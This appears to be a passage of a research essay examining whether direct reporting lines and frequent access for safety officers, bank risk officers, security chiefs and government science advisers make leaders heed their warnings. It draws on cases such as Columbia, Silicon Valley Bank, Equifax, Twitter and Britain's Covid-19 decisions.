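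The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by the former secretary of state William Rogers, reported in June 1986 that nobody had thought to invite a safety officer to the teleconference. At two of NASA's centres, the safety offices worked under the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office, whose head would report directly to the Administrator, the head of NASA. The office would also have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked.

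In 1986, after the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had not carried out the rest of the recommendation as the commission intended. The head of the office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff at the space centres still depended for funding on the programmes they checked.

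### The requests for photographs

The Board was investigating the loss of another shuttle, Columbia. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Film of the launch did not show how badly the wing was damaged, so engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph it in orbit. The Board identified three separate requests for these photographs.

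| Day of the flight | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, who led the group reviewing launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale contacted the Defense Department on day 7 |
| 6 | Bob White, a manager at a NASA contractor | Lambert Austin, a shuttle engineering manager | Austin made inquiries at the Defense Department |
| 6 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack told Rocha that the shuttle programme was not asking for outside help |

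All three requests got past the first person who heard about the problem, and two led to contact with the people who could have taken the images. The requests stopped at Linda Ham, who chaired the group of managers in charge of the mission. When she learned of the contact with the Defense Department, she asked several managers, but not the team assessing the damage, whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images. None of the managers knew of one, so she ended the effort.

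Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had made his request through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command, and the Board found that managers therefore saw it as something the engineers wanted, not something the mission needed. The route a warning took affected how seriously people treated it, independently of how high it went.

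The request also reached the office that the Rogers Commission had asked for. On day 7, a safety manager at NASA headquarters discussed the images with Bryan O'Connor, the head of the safety office, who reported directly to the Administrator, but no action followed. A week later the same manager raised the matter with the official in charge of all human spaceflight, who would accept images only if taking them did not interfere with other work. NASA obtained none. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

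The new office had clearly changed who attended meetings. Nobody had invited safety staff to the teleconference about Challenger's seals, whereas they attended the meetings about Columbia's wing. But the Board found that they went along with the analysis when they should have questioned it. They lacked the means to do detailed analyses of their own, so they had little evidence with which to challenge the programme's view that the foam was not a danger.

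This is fairly strong evidence that a direct reporting line at the top is not enough, because the person who had one heard about the request while there was still time. The Board judged that if managers had understood the damage by about day 7, launching another shuttle to rescue the crew would have been risky but feasible. The case is weaker evidence against the Rogers Commission's full proposal, which NASA never tried. The Board in effect repeated that proposal when it recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

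Two accidents also don't show how NASA usually treated warnings, since it flew 87 successful shuttle missions between them. In June 2002, an inspector noticed tiny cracks in the metal liners of a shuttle's fuel lines, and NASA stopped all flights for about four months while it dealt with them. NASA had the same reporting lines then as it did at Columbia's last launch seven months later. But the cracks were visible and anyone could check them, whereas the damage to Columbia's wing had not been seen, and the photographs were meant to reveal it.

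### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

By contrast, the CRO of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology companies, gave up the role in April 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that the bank appointed a successor to Laura Izurieta, Kim Olson, in January 2023, while Insurance Journal (2023) gave the date as December 2022. The bank failed in March 2023. It had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and the customers then rushed to withdraw their money.

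Banks that survive also go without a chief risk officer (CRO) at times, so the vacancy alone may not explain SVB's failure. In ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), Clifford Rossi, a former CRO of Citigroup's consumer lending group, recalled that his post had been empty for eight months before he took it in 2007. He still thought such a gap made it harder to manage risk properly. JPMorgan's chief executive also once acted as CRO while that post was open, according to American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence*.

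The timing of SVB's decisions is more informative. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled on a dispute between the successor to the bank's parent company and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which took over the failed bank. Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit* reports that the judge accepted expert evidence that mismanagement of the bank's bonds had cost at least $4.52 billion. The expert based this figure on $32.7 billion of long-term bonds that SVB bought in the first nine months of 2021, when it was already over its own limit for interest-rate risk. In July 2022, while the CRO post was vacant, the bank also dropped the hedges that protected it against rising rates, and this cost about $636 million more. By these figures, nearly nine-tenths of the damage came from decisions that SVB made while it still had a CRO.

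Fortune noted that that CRO reported directly to the board's risk committee, the arrangement that supporters of direct access recommend. The bank's limit on interest-rate risk worked as an automatic warning. The judge found that the risk committee, the chief executive and Izurieta all knew the bank was continuously over this limit and failed to challenge the managers responsible. Those managers said they had doubted the model behind the figures, which the judge dismissed as a pretext. The finance chief, one of those managers, received his largest ever cash bonus in 2021, about $1.4 million.

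The judge also wrote that Izurieta had "virtually abdicated" her role. She disputes such criticism. When the FDIC sued her and other former executives and directors in a separate case, her lawyers said she had given sound advice on risk before she stepped down (Claims Journal, 2025). Depending on which account is right, either the bank rejected her warnings or she did not use her direct reporting line to give them.

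In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that SVB's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks, and that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was. The empty CRO post may have made things worse, because a CRO might have argued against dropping the hedges, but filling it sooner would not have reversed the bank's 2021 purchases.

### Banks that chose a committee and banks that had to

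Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, compared banks that created a risk committee because of Dodd-Frank with banks that had done so earlier by choice. Like the earlier study, theirs found no fall in risk at the banks required to create a committee. The banks that had chosen to create one had smaller losses on their worst trading days but larger everyday swings in their share price.

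The benefit was clearest at banks that acted voluntarily and whose committees included people with experience or training in finance and risk. Raising these members' share of the committee from zero to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to about 0.25% of the bank's assets, compared with an average bad-loan level of around 0.5%. The researchers found no such benefit at the banks that acted because of the law. Rossi similarly complained that the directors on SVB's risk committee seemed to have so little expertise in risk management.

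Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks. The chairs described regular direct contact with their CROs, often without the chief executive, and did not seem to approve whatever managers proposed. But they also said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, so a legal requirement meant to increase attention to risk can also use up some of that attention. When asked how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy, they gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That could mean that managers proposed sensible policies, or that committees seldom used their excellent access to the CRO to change anything.

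The difference between banks that chose to create a committee and the rest may be another selection effect, or a committee may help only when the board wants to listen to it. Either way, regulators have little reason to expect that ordering a reluctant bank to create a committee will make the bank safer.

Congress partly reversed the experiment in 2018, when it raised the threshold for a compulsory risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion and loosened other rules for banks. Yilmaz (2023) found that risk and profits then rose at the large banks subject to lighter oversight, so regulation as a whole probably had restrained them. But because the law relaxed so many rules at once, the effect of committees or CROs can't be separated from the rest.

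Neither Dodd-Frank study isolated a change in whom an existing CRO reports to, and neither counted warnings before and after. Supervisors could do both, because they can require a bank to change whom its CRO reports to and they already read risk committee minutes. Those minutes should show what the CRO raised and what the directors did about it.

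## Whether security chiefs do better outside the technology department

In banking, supporters of a direct line mostly want the CRO to be able to bypass the finance director or the chief executive. In information security, the executive to bypass is the chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's computer systems. Most chief information security officers (CISOs), who protect an organisation's data and systems, work in the technology department, but many security specialists think CISOs should work outside it.

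### Four hours offline

Suppose a retailer's CISO learns of a flaw that would let attackers into the company's online shop. The software's maker has published a patch that fixes it, but installing the patch would take the shop offline for four hours. The CISO also wants $2 million to replace the oldest part of the system. The CIO has promised to keep the shop running 99.9% of the time this quarter, which allows little more than two hours offline. The CIO has also promised to open a new payment service on time and within budget, and would miss these targets by agreeing to both requests. The CISO's appraisal is also written by the CIO.

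In CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), the consultant Brian Levine compares this conflict of interest to having a fire marshal report to someone whose bonus depends on cutting the number of sprinklers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?* adds that a good CIO wants to collect as much valuable data as possible, while a good CISO wants to keep the amount small enough to protect. When they disagree, the CIO usually wins because, as TechTarget's *Ideal CISO reporting structure is to high-level business leaders* points out, a CIO can veto what the CISO does and control what the CISO works on.

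But the bank's finance director only had to pass on the analyst's note, whereas the CIO has to act on many security warnings, because the CIO's own staff install the patches. A CISO who moves to another department no longer depends on the CIO for an appraisal but still needs the CIO's help.

This is a good reason to stay in the technology department. A CISO there can hear about new systems while engineers are still designing them, and can often get a server patched without asking anyone more senior. The CIO also understands the warning and has time to discuss it, whereas a busy chief executive may have little idea what the software does. *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025), from the security research firm IANS, adds that technology departments are used to large budgets and have people to manage them, while a legal department may not. IANS also recommends that the CIO and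 CISO settle trade-offs directly, because the rest of the company sees technology and security as one combined cost. Flavio Villanustre, the CISO of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, agrees that there is a conflict of interest, but told CSO Online that forcing CISOs to report to the finance chief or general counsel could backfire by weakening their ties to IT.

CISOs who report outside IT also report to very different executives. TechTarget recommends reporting to a CRO only if the company has a mature risk programme and the CRO reports to the chief executive. It suspects that companies which put the CISO under the finance chief mainly want to satisfy their auditors. Andy Ellis, a former security chief at Akamai Technologies, would have the CISO report to the chief executive. *Why CISOs should report to the CEO* (Kell, 2024) gives his second choice as the chief technology officer, who is also a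 technologist. Ellis objects to the CIO partly because a CIO may oversee only the company's internal systems, while the CISO has to protect all of its technology.

### Who CISOs report to

Most CISOs still report within the technology department. Hildreth (2026), in *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*, describes a survey of 662 CISOs that IANS and the recruiters Artico Search carried out between April and November 2025. About 64% reported to someone in IT and 36% to a business leader. According to CSO Online, only 11% reported to the chief executive, and 5% each to the finance chief, the CRO and the legal chief.

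CISOs who report to the chief executive are more common at smaller companies. Among CISOs with executive rank, IANS found that 35% reported to the chief executive at companies with revenues of up to $1 billion, compared with 12% at larger ones. This complicates any comparison of breaches by reporting line, because smaller companies have fewer systems to attack and less to lose.

Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, examined firms that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014. CISOs hired for new posts tended to report to the chief executive, while those who replaced someone tended to report to the CIO. Chief executives may take a personal interest in a new post and later hand it over to the CIO, or firms that were creating the post may have differed from firms that already had one. Either way, a comparison of the two reporting lines may partly be a comparison of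 new security programmes with old ones.

### What the surveys found

For *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs*, the research firm Forrester asked people who make security decisions to describe their organisations, and grouped the answers by the CISO's reporting line.

| Respondents who | CISO reports to chief executive or board | CISO reports to IT | CISO reports to another executive, usually the CRO |
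|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated three to five breaches | 19% | 29% | 27% |
| Said employees knew their security responsibilities | 87% | 80% | 76% |

The last column is the most relevant to the argument for moving CISOs out of IT. Respondents whose CISOs reported to someone outside IT other than the chief executive estimated nearly as many breaches as those whose CISOs reported within IT, and they rated employees' awareness slightly lower. Taken at face value, these figures support having the CISO report to the chief executive but give little reason to move the CISO to another executive.

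These figures are hard to take at face value, however, because respondents were estimating and the published results cover only the range of three to five breaches. A group with fewer organisations in that range might have more with six. Forrester's public summary also doesn't give the number of respondents. A gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance with 100 in each group, but probably not with 200.

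Company size could also explain the whole gap. Suppose 15% of small companies and 35% of large ones suffer three to five breaches, whoever the CISO reports to. If 80% of the companies in the chief executive's group are small, but only 30% of those in the IT group are, the two groups will report rates of 19% and 29%, as in the table.

Forrester also found that 83% of respondents in the chief executive's group said they easily got the funding they needed, against 75% in the IT group. This finding bears more directly on whether leaders act on what security staff tell them. But a CISO who asks for little will also find it easy to get funding, and a funding request need not contain a warning.

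An older survey found larger differences. CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) covers a worldwide survey of more than 9,000 people by the accounting firm PwC and the magazines *CSO* and *CIO*. Organisations whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. Losses were also lower when the CISO reported to almost any other senior figure, such as the finance chief or the board. Unlike Forrester's figures, these suggest that it helps for the CISO to report to someone other than the CIO.

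The PwC comparison has the same problem with company size. Losses differed much more than downtime did, as one would expect if the organisations with CISOs under the CIO were bigger, since an hour offline costs a big company more. The 2014 column was a reply to the security specialist John Pescatore, who had said there was "zero real-world correlation" between security and whether the CISO reported to the CIO. The survey found some correlation in what respondents reported, but it doesn't show that the reporting line caused the differences.

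In 2021, ISACA, a professional association, reported on a survey it had sent to more than 3,600 certified security managers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, confidence in detecting attacks did not differ significantly between organisations whose security teams reported to a CISO and those whose teams reported to a CIO. But the CISOs in the first group may well have reported to a CIO themselves, so the comparison doesn't show whether security chiefs do better outside the technology department. Confidence is also a poor guide to ability, since a team that misses most attacks may still feel quite confident.

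The same survey did find that CIOs were more likely than CISOs to believe that their board made security a priority (61% versus 47%). If the CIO briefs the board instead of the CISO, the CIO may see little need to press the matter further.

### Breaches on the record

Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, used public records instead of asking security staff. They found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team had fewer breaches between 2003 and 2008.

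*Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets* (Kwon, 2010) includes an earlier version of the research, covering 1,462 American companies and 232 breaches reported in the news. Having an IT executive in top management was associated with about 31% lower odds of a breach the next year, after allowing for the company's performance and how heavily its industry used IT. For a company with a 10% risk of a breach, that would mean a risk of about 7%. However, the estimate is only 1.7 times the standard error given in a poster on the same research, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status in a Top Management* (Kwon, Rees and Wang), so the result could be due to chance.

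The result was clearer for weaknesses in IT controls, where the odds were about half as high. External auditors identified these weaknesses, which makes them a useful check on companies' own reports.

But an "IT executive" in this research could be a CIO, a chief security officer or a CISO, so a company with a powerful CIO counts as having one even if its CISO reports to that CIO. The findings therefore support having someone who understands technology near the top, but they don't show that the CISO should leave the CIO's department. If anything, they may favour a strong CIO, because the data covered only the five to nine best-paid executives at each company, and few CISOs were likely to be among them. Kwon also found more breaches where IT executives had changed more often than other executives, so a reorganisation that drives out an experienced CISO could do some harm even if it improves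 the reporting line.

Other researchers have studied the superior's attitude to risk and expertise. *Does CIO risk appetite matter?* (2019) found fewer breaches at companies with more cautious CIOs, especially if the chief executive was cautious too. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer reported breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. A CISO might therefore do better under a cautious CIO than under a bold chief executive who doesn't understand the warning. Selection effects are a problem here as well.

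### Finding more breaches

A company can count only the breaches it notices, and a CISO who reports outside IT may help it notice more. *The Influence of a Good Relationship between the Internal Audit and Information* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) examined how well companies' security staff worked with their internal auditors, who check whether the company follows its own rules. The two groups worked together better where the CISO reported independently of IT. Companies where they worked together better reported more control weaknesses and detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents caused material harm.

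Suppose, for example, that attackers get into a company 20 times in a year and the company notices five of the intrusions. It then moves its CISO out of IT. The next year attackers get in 12 times and the company notices nine. Recorded breaches have risen by 80% even though actual intrusions have fallen by 40%, so anyone who judged the move by recorded breaches would want to reverse it.

The same reasoning weakens Forrester's evidence, since respondents who estimated few breaches may have missed many. A finding of more incidents is just as ambiguous. Steinbart and colleagues treat detection as a sign of effective security, which is reasonable for incidents caught before they do harm. But a rise in incidents caught only after doing harm could mean either better detection or more damage.

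Public reports of breaches depend less on the security team, because customers or the attackers may reveal a breach. Executives still influence when the company discloses it. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, found that companies reported breaches to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sooner when their digital executives earned more, and later when other executives earned more.

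Gao also followed companies over several years and compared CISOs who reported inside and outside IT. Greater attention to security tended to go with lower operating income, but this association was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. Unlike most research on breaches, the study directly examines the reporting line, but it measures the financial cost of security, not whether companies were safer.

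### What companies now have to disclose

American disclosure rules could eventually provide better data. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, public companies must use Item 1C of their annual reports to describe how their directors and managers oversee cybersecurity risk, starting with financial years that ended on or after 15 December 2023. In principle, researchers could use these disclosures to record whom the CISO reports to at thousands of companies, then track which companies suffer breaches.

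Most companies don't say whom their CISO reports to. Board Cybersecurity, a resource for company directors, found that only 41% of 2,710 early filings mentioned a CISO or chief security officer. Material Incidents' *CISO Reporting Structure* started with about 3,500 filings, found 830 in which a CISO led the security programme, and identified the CISO's superior in only 432. Nearly 40% of those 432 CISOs reported to a CIO. Companies that volunteer this information may be the ones most comfortable with their arrangements.

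Some filings said that the CISO reported to the board of directors. Material Incidents left these out because they probably referred to regular briefings, which are a form of access, not a reporting line. The filings are also a poor record of access, since only 33% of those reviewed in PwC's *Unpacking the first wave of Form 10-K cyber disclosures* stated how often the board received updates. A report on boards and CISOs described in Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) suggests that good oversight depends less on the frequency of updates than on the depth of discussion and clarity about who decides.

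Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, note that companies scatter discussion of security through long documents full of legal language. Varghese and Bui (2026), in *From Oversight to Resilience*, are using an AI language model to extract this information. They plan to test whether companies with independent CISOs are better able to respond to incidents, and to link this to what happened after breaches, but they have not yet reported results. The link to breaches will be especially valuable because their measures of the CISO's independence and the company's ability to respond come from the same filings. A company that writes thorough disclosures could score well on both without being safer.

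### Equifax: security under the legal chief

In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of 148 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Its chief security officer, Susan Mauldin, worked outside the technology department and reported to the chief legal officer. According to SANS's *The Congressional Report on Equifax Hack*, an earlier security chief had reported to the chief information officer, but the company moved the post about ten years earlier because the two did not get on. The company did not move security back when new people took over both jobs.

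Equifax's security staff learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software the company used for its web applications. Company policy gave the IT department 48 hours to patch critical flaws. The department failed to patch this one, and attackers used the flaw to get in. A 2015 audit had already found more than 8,500 vulnerabilities with overdue patches.

Republican staff of the US House Oversight Committee investigated the Equifax breach for 14 months and called it "entirely preventable" (*Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, 2018). They blamed unclear lines of authority in IT management, which they said had left a gap between developing IT policies and carrying them out. Equifax had also let a digital certificate lapse for 19 months, so it could not see the data leaving during the attack.

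A higher reporting line might not have helped with the patch, because the people who needed to act were in the IT department. Putting security under the legal chief freed the security chief from the CIO's control but gave her no power over the CIO's staff. SANS, a security training organisation, considers this separation the ultimate reason for the breach, because the two departments rarely communicated.

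Equifax comes unusually close to a decisive test because it moved the security chief's post for reasons of personality, not because its attitude to risk had changed. But nobody logged its warnings before and after the move, and two executives who could not work together might have harmed security under any reporting line. The House investigators also blamed old, complex systems and an aggressive growth strategy. After the breach, Equifax had its new CISO report directly to the chief executive. The case is therefore good evidence against moving the CISO just anywhere outside IT, but much weaker evidence against having the CISO report to the chief executive, who can order the CIO to install a patch.

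### Twitter: a line to the chief executive

Peiter Zatko, a well-known former hacker, joined Twitter as its most senior security executive in November 2020 and reported directly to the chief executive, according to The Stack. Twitter also had a separate CISO, Rinki Sethi. Parag Agrawal, then chief executive, fired Zatko in January 2022.

Zatko's complaint became public that summer. He alleged that executives had told him to give the board an oral report on his first findings instead of a detailed written one, and to present selected data that gave a false impression of progress (ASIS International). In September he told the Senate that Twitter's leaders were misleading "even its own board of directors" (Fortune, 2022). His lawyers said that the board had received "whitewashed" information in late 2021, and that the company fired him two weeks after he clashed with Agrawal and a board member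 over it (Firstpost).

Mediaite's *Twitter CEO Shreds Blockbuster Whistleblower Report as 'False Narrative Riddle With Inconsistencies'* reproduces a memo to staff in which Agrawal called Zatko's claims a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said Twitter had dismissed him for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". Zatko's lawyers denied this. According to Good Morning America, they also said he had repeatedly raised his concerns with the board, so by their account the directors had heard at least some of his warnings.

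If Zatko is right, moving security out of IT gave him a superior with a different conflict of interest. His complaint alleged that some employees could earn $10 million bonuses for increasing the number of daily users, a goal that would compete with security for money and attention. A chief executive can also filter what the board hears, as a CIO can with the chief executive. The remedy would be a secondary reporting line to the board, as with a CRO, plus the right to submit written reports that the chief executive cannot edit.

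If Twitter is right, Zatko's position near the top could not make up for his poor performance, and a better reporting line would not have helped. But written reports would still have let the directors judge the quality of his work for themselves before Agrawal fired him.

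## Whether advisers who see a head of government more often are heeded more

Some government advisers see a president or prime minister every day, while others see one a few times a year. That range makes governments better than companies for studying whether frequent contact makes leaders more likely to act on a warning. If contact itself persuades, leaders should act on more of the warnings they get from advisers they see more often.

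### Counting the meetings

Britain's Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and cabinet on science. According to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*, the adviser reports to both the prime minister and the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked how often the adviser and the prime minister meet, but have not received a figure.

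In March 2021, Boris Johnson was asked for the number of meetings in each quarter since March 2020 (Parallel Parliament, *Prime Minister*, 2021). He answered only that he had "regular meetings" with ministers, officials and others, including the adviser. When an MP asked about later months, he replied that governments did not normally disclose details of internal meetings, and cited answers from 2012 and 2016 (Parallel Parliament, *Prime Minister*, 2022).

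MPs had the same trouble with ministers who have scientific advisers in their own departments. Research Professional News reported that Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Commons science committee he was "unaware" of any order against disclosing the figures. It also reported that after the committee's chair, Greg Clark, complained, Vallance called the non-disclosure "disappointing" and promised new guidance.

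Besides meeting counts, a researcher would need records of what became of the advice, and the government kept little track of that too. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Vallance said that the office supporting him had perhaps put too much emphasis on producing reports. The office was only then setting up a process to check what resulted from them.

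American researchers have more records to work with. Presidents' staff keep daily diaries of whom the president met or telephoned and when, and presidential libraries eventually release them. The Obama and Biden administrations also published logs of visitors to the White House. But advisers who work there do not sign in as visitors, and neither the diaries nor the logs record what anyone said.

Minutes and memos fill some of that gap. Snyder compiled the issues raised from 1947 to 1993 at presidents' meetings of the National Security Council (NSC), which brings together their main advisers on foreign policy and defence. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues collected 2,685 discussions between presidents and their foreign policy advisers from 1947 to 1988. Researchers can use such records to compare what advisers said with what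 the president decided, though usually decades later.

### Daily meetings during foot-and-mouth

In 2001 foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among cattle, sheep and pigs, spread across Britain. Government Chief Scientific Adviser David King met Prime Minister Tony Blair at least once a day for six weeks, according to the Institute for Government.

Blair's government also took the advice of King and the scientists around him. From late March, it tried to slaughter the animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. On its own, the case fits the idea that frequent access leads governments to act on warnings.

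But Blair badly needed the advice to work. The existing measures were failing, and he put off a general election, widely expected in May, until June. He would probably have listened to anyone with a credible plan for ending the epidemic, and weekly meetings might have been enough to persuade him to adopt King's. Daily meetings are more likely to have helped with the smaller decisions that followed, as new figures arrived each day.

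However, the advice may have been wrong. Some veterinary scientists later argued that the epidemic was declining before the slaughter on neighbouring farms could have had much effect.

### The same advisers, heeded and refused

A better test would be whether a leader's response to the same adviser still varied when the amount of contact stayed the same. Britain came close to these conditions in 2020. Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, advised Johnson throughout the year and led the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gave the government scientific advice on Covid-19.

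The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes how his government responded to three pieces of advice about England.

| 2020 | Scientific advice | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| March | Impose a mandatory lockdown | Imposed one on 23 March |
| Early July | Easing most restrictions would be high-risk | Eased most of them on 4 July |
| September | Impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown | Chose weaker restrictions, then a second lockdown on 5 November |

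The warning reached Johnson in September. He spoke to Whitty and Vallance by video on 21 September, and the next day he sided with his finance minister, Rishi Sunak, against cabinet colleagues who wanted a lockdown, according to The Week's *Revealed*. SAGE also warned that restrictions such as the "rule of six", a limit on the size of gatherings, were unlikely to be effective. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the Inquiry found Johnson nevertheless continued to reject the circuit breaker.

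Johnson was in regular contact with the same two advisers, so the amount of contact cannot easily explain why he took their advice in March and refused it in September. A lack of information cannot easily explain it either. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that by the autumn scientists understood the virus better, data had improved and every government had ample warning.

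The politics had changed, however. In March, hospitals would have been overwhelmed within weeks without a lockdown. By September, Johnson had seen the harm a lockdown did, and Sunak, who also had plenty of access to him, was arguing against another. An adviser's contact with a leader matters only relative to that of the people arguing the other way, so if both sides double their meetings, neither gains much.

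This test has two weaknesses. First, without published figures, nobody outside government can confirm that Johnson saw his advisers as often in September as in March. He could have settled this by answering the question he declined in March 2021, which asked about the spring and autumn of 2020 separately. Second, the advisers may have had some influence even in September, and without them he might have imposed no restrictions at all.

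Johnson's indecision also makes it harder to judge whether frequent access helped. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* reports the Inquiry's finding that he "repeatedly changed his mind" about tougher restrictions in September and October. Perhaps the scientists persuaded him for a while, until someone else talked him out of it, in which case how recently an adviser had seen him mattered more than how often.

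In early March, close contact also exposed Johnson to his advisers' mistakes. According to Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, the Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that the scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment. Vallance later told the Inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the epidemic with precision, the BBC reported. The Inquiry cites modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July.

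The UK's other governments responded differently to similar warnings that autumn. Welsh ministers learned on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, and began a two-week lockdown 18 days later. Northern Ireland's advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions, but its politically divided ministers agreed to four. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames Northern Ireland's poor decisions on political disputes, not on a shortage of scientists at meetings.

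### Who chooses how often to meet

Most comparisons between advisers are weaker than the one between March and September, because leaders choose whom to see. They call in people whose advice they already mean to take, and they hold more meetings in a crisis, when they are also more likely to act. Frequent contact may therefore result from influence or from the crisis, rather than cause leaders to act.

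A single event can increase both scientists' meetings with a president and their influence, as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did in October 1957. President Eisenhower reportedly saw more scientists in the next two weeks than in the whole previous year (Pielke and Klein 2009, *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President*). Earlier in 1957 he had said that he had given no thought to putting a scientist in a White House policy post, but after the launch he created one, partly to show the public that he was responding.

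Frequent meetings can appear to make a leader heed an adviser when she was already interested in the adviser's subject. Suppose a prime minister has 20 advisers, each responsible for a different subject. She already cares about ten of the subjects, so she meets each of those advisers 24 times a year and acts on 60% of their warnings. She meets each of the other ten four times a year and acts on 10%. A researcher would find that the advisers she sees more often are heeded six times as often. Yet if she would have acted on the same warnings after a single meeting, the 20 extra meetings a year with each adviser had no effect on whether she acted.

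The bias can also run the other way, making frequent contact look useless or harmful even if each meeting makes action a little more likely. An adviser may ask for more meetings after the leader rejects a warning, so a failed warning might take five meetings and a successful warning one. Studies that count board and risk committee meetings have the same problem, because these groups may meet more often when a company or bank is in trouble.

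Leaders can also decide whether to have an adviser at all. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Whitty said the department responsible for local government had gone so long without a chief scientist because one of its ministers had seen little use for scientific advice. The committee was asking because that summer's fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, had raised technical questions about cladding and fridges. A comparison of departments would probably find that those without a chief scientist heeded scientific advice less, but a minister's low regard for such advice could explain both the vacancy and the inattention.

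Whitty also told the committee that every minister he had met appreciated a clear, private account of the evidence. Asked whether advisers generally gave such accounts, he replied, "If they survive, they do." So the advisers who can describe good relations with ministers are the ones who stayed in their posts, and some of them may have softened their advice to stay.

### The president's science adviser

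In the United States, the argument has often been about the science adviser's rank. President George W. Bush did not give his adviser, John Marburger, the title of "assistant to the president" that Marburger's immediate predecessors had held. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Marburger's staff moved to a building down the street from the White House. Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, insisted that Marburger was closer to the pulse of the White House than any previous science adviser, a claim Pielke and Klein call rather implausible.

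Former White House science advisers called access to the president critical, partly because it marked them as insiders and so helped them deal with the rest of the government (Guinnessy 2008, *How important is the White House science adviser?*). If they are right, contact with a president could help an adviser work with other officials even when the president ignores the advice. But Neal Lane, who advised President Clinton, said that influence depended on whether the people around the president thought the adviser had something to add.

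President Trump left the post of science adviser empty for more than 18 months after taking office in 2017. Michael Kratsios, a technology official with a degree in political science, handled much of the work. In Government Executive's *Science in the Age of Trump*, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, described Kratsios as intelligent and energetic but said he lacked clout because he had no direct access to Trump and needed someone else's help to send him a memo or get an appointment.

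Holdren's point about the memo is good, but he had held the job himself and was bound to think it important. The vacancy was also Trump's own choice, so it is hard to say whether science had less influence because the post was empty or because the president had little interest in filling it. The vacancy may have mattered less where Congress made the final decision. The administration sought steep cuts to research in its first budget, and Congress rejected most of them.

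Pielke and Klein think that both scientists and their critics overrate the post of presidential science adviser. They interviewed seven current and former advisers, who had served presidents from Lyndon Johnson to George W. Bush, and concluded that the adviser was highly influential only briefly, in the years just after Sputnik, and has since mainly coordinated budgets and programmes. Meanwhile, expert advice spread throughout the government. About 350 scientists advised it in 1950, and about 8,000 did so on some 400 committees in 2003. A president who rarely sees the science adviser may therefore still get plenty of scientific advice through the departments that use it.

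Their interviews also show that more meetings would sometimes have made no difference, because the president already agreed with his adviser's technical assessment. President Carter's political staff wanted him to promise that the country would get 20% of its energy from renewable sources by 2000. Frank Press, his science adviser, thought this was unachievable, but Carter made the promise anyway. On this and several other occasions, Carter told Press that he agreed with the technical assessment but would do something else for political reasons. Press considered this reasonable.

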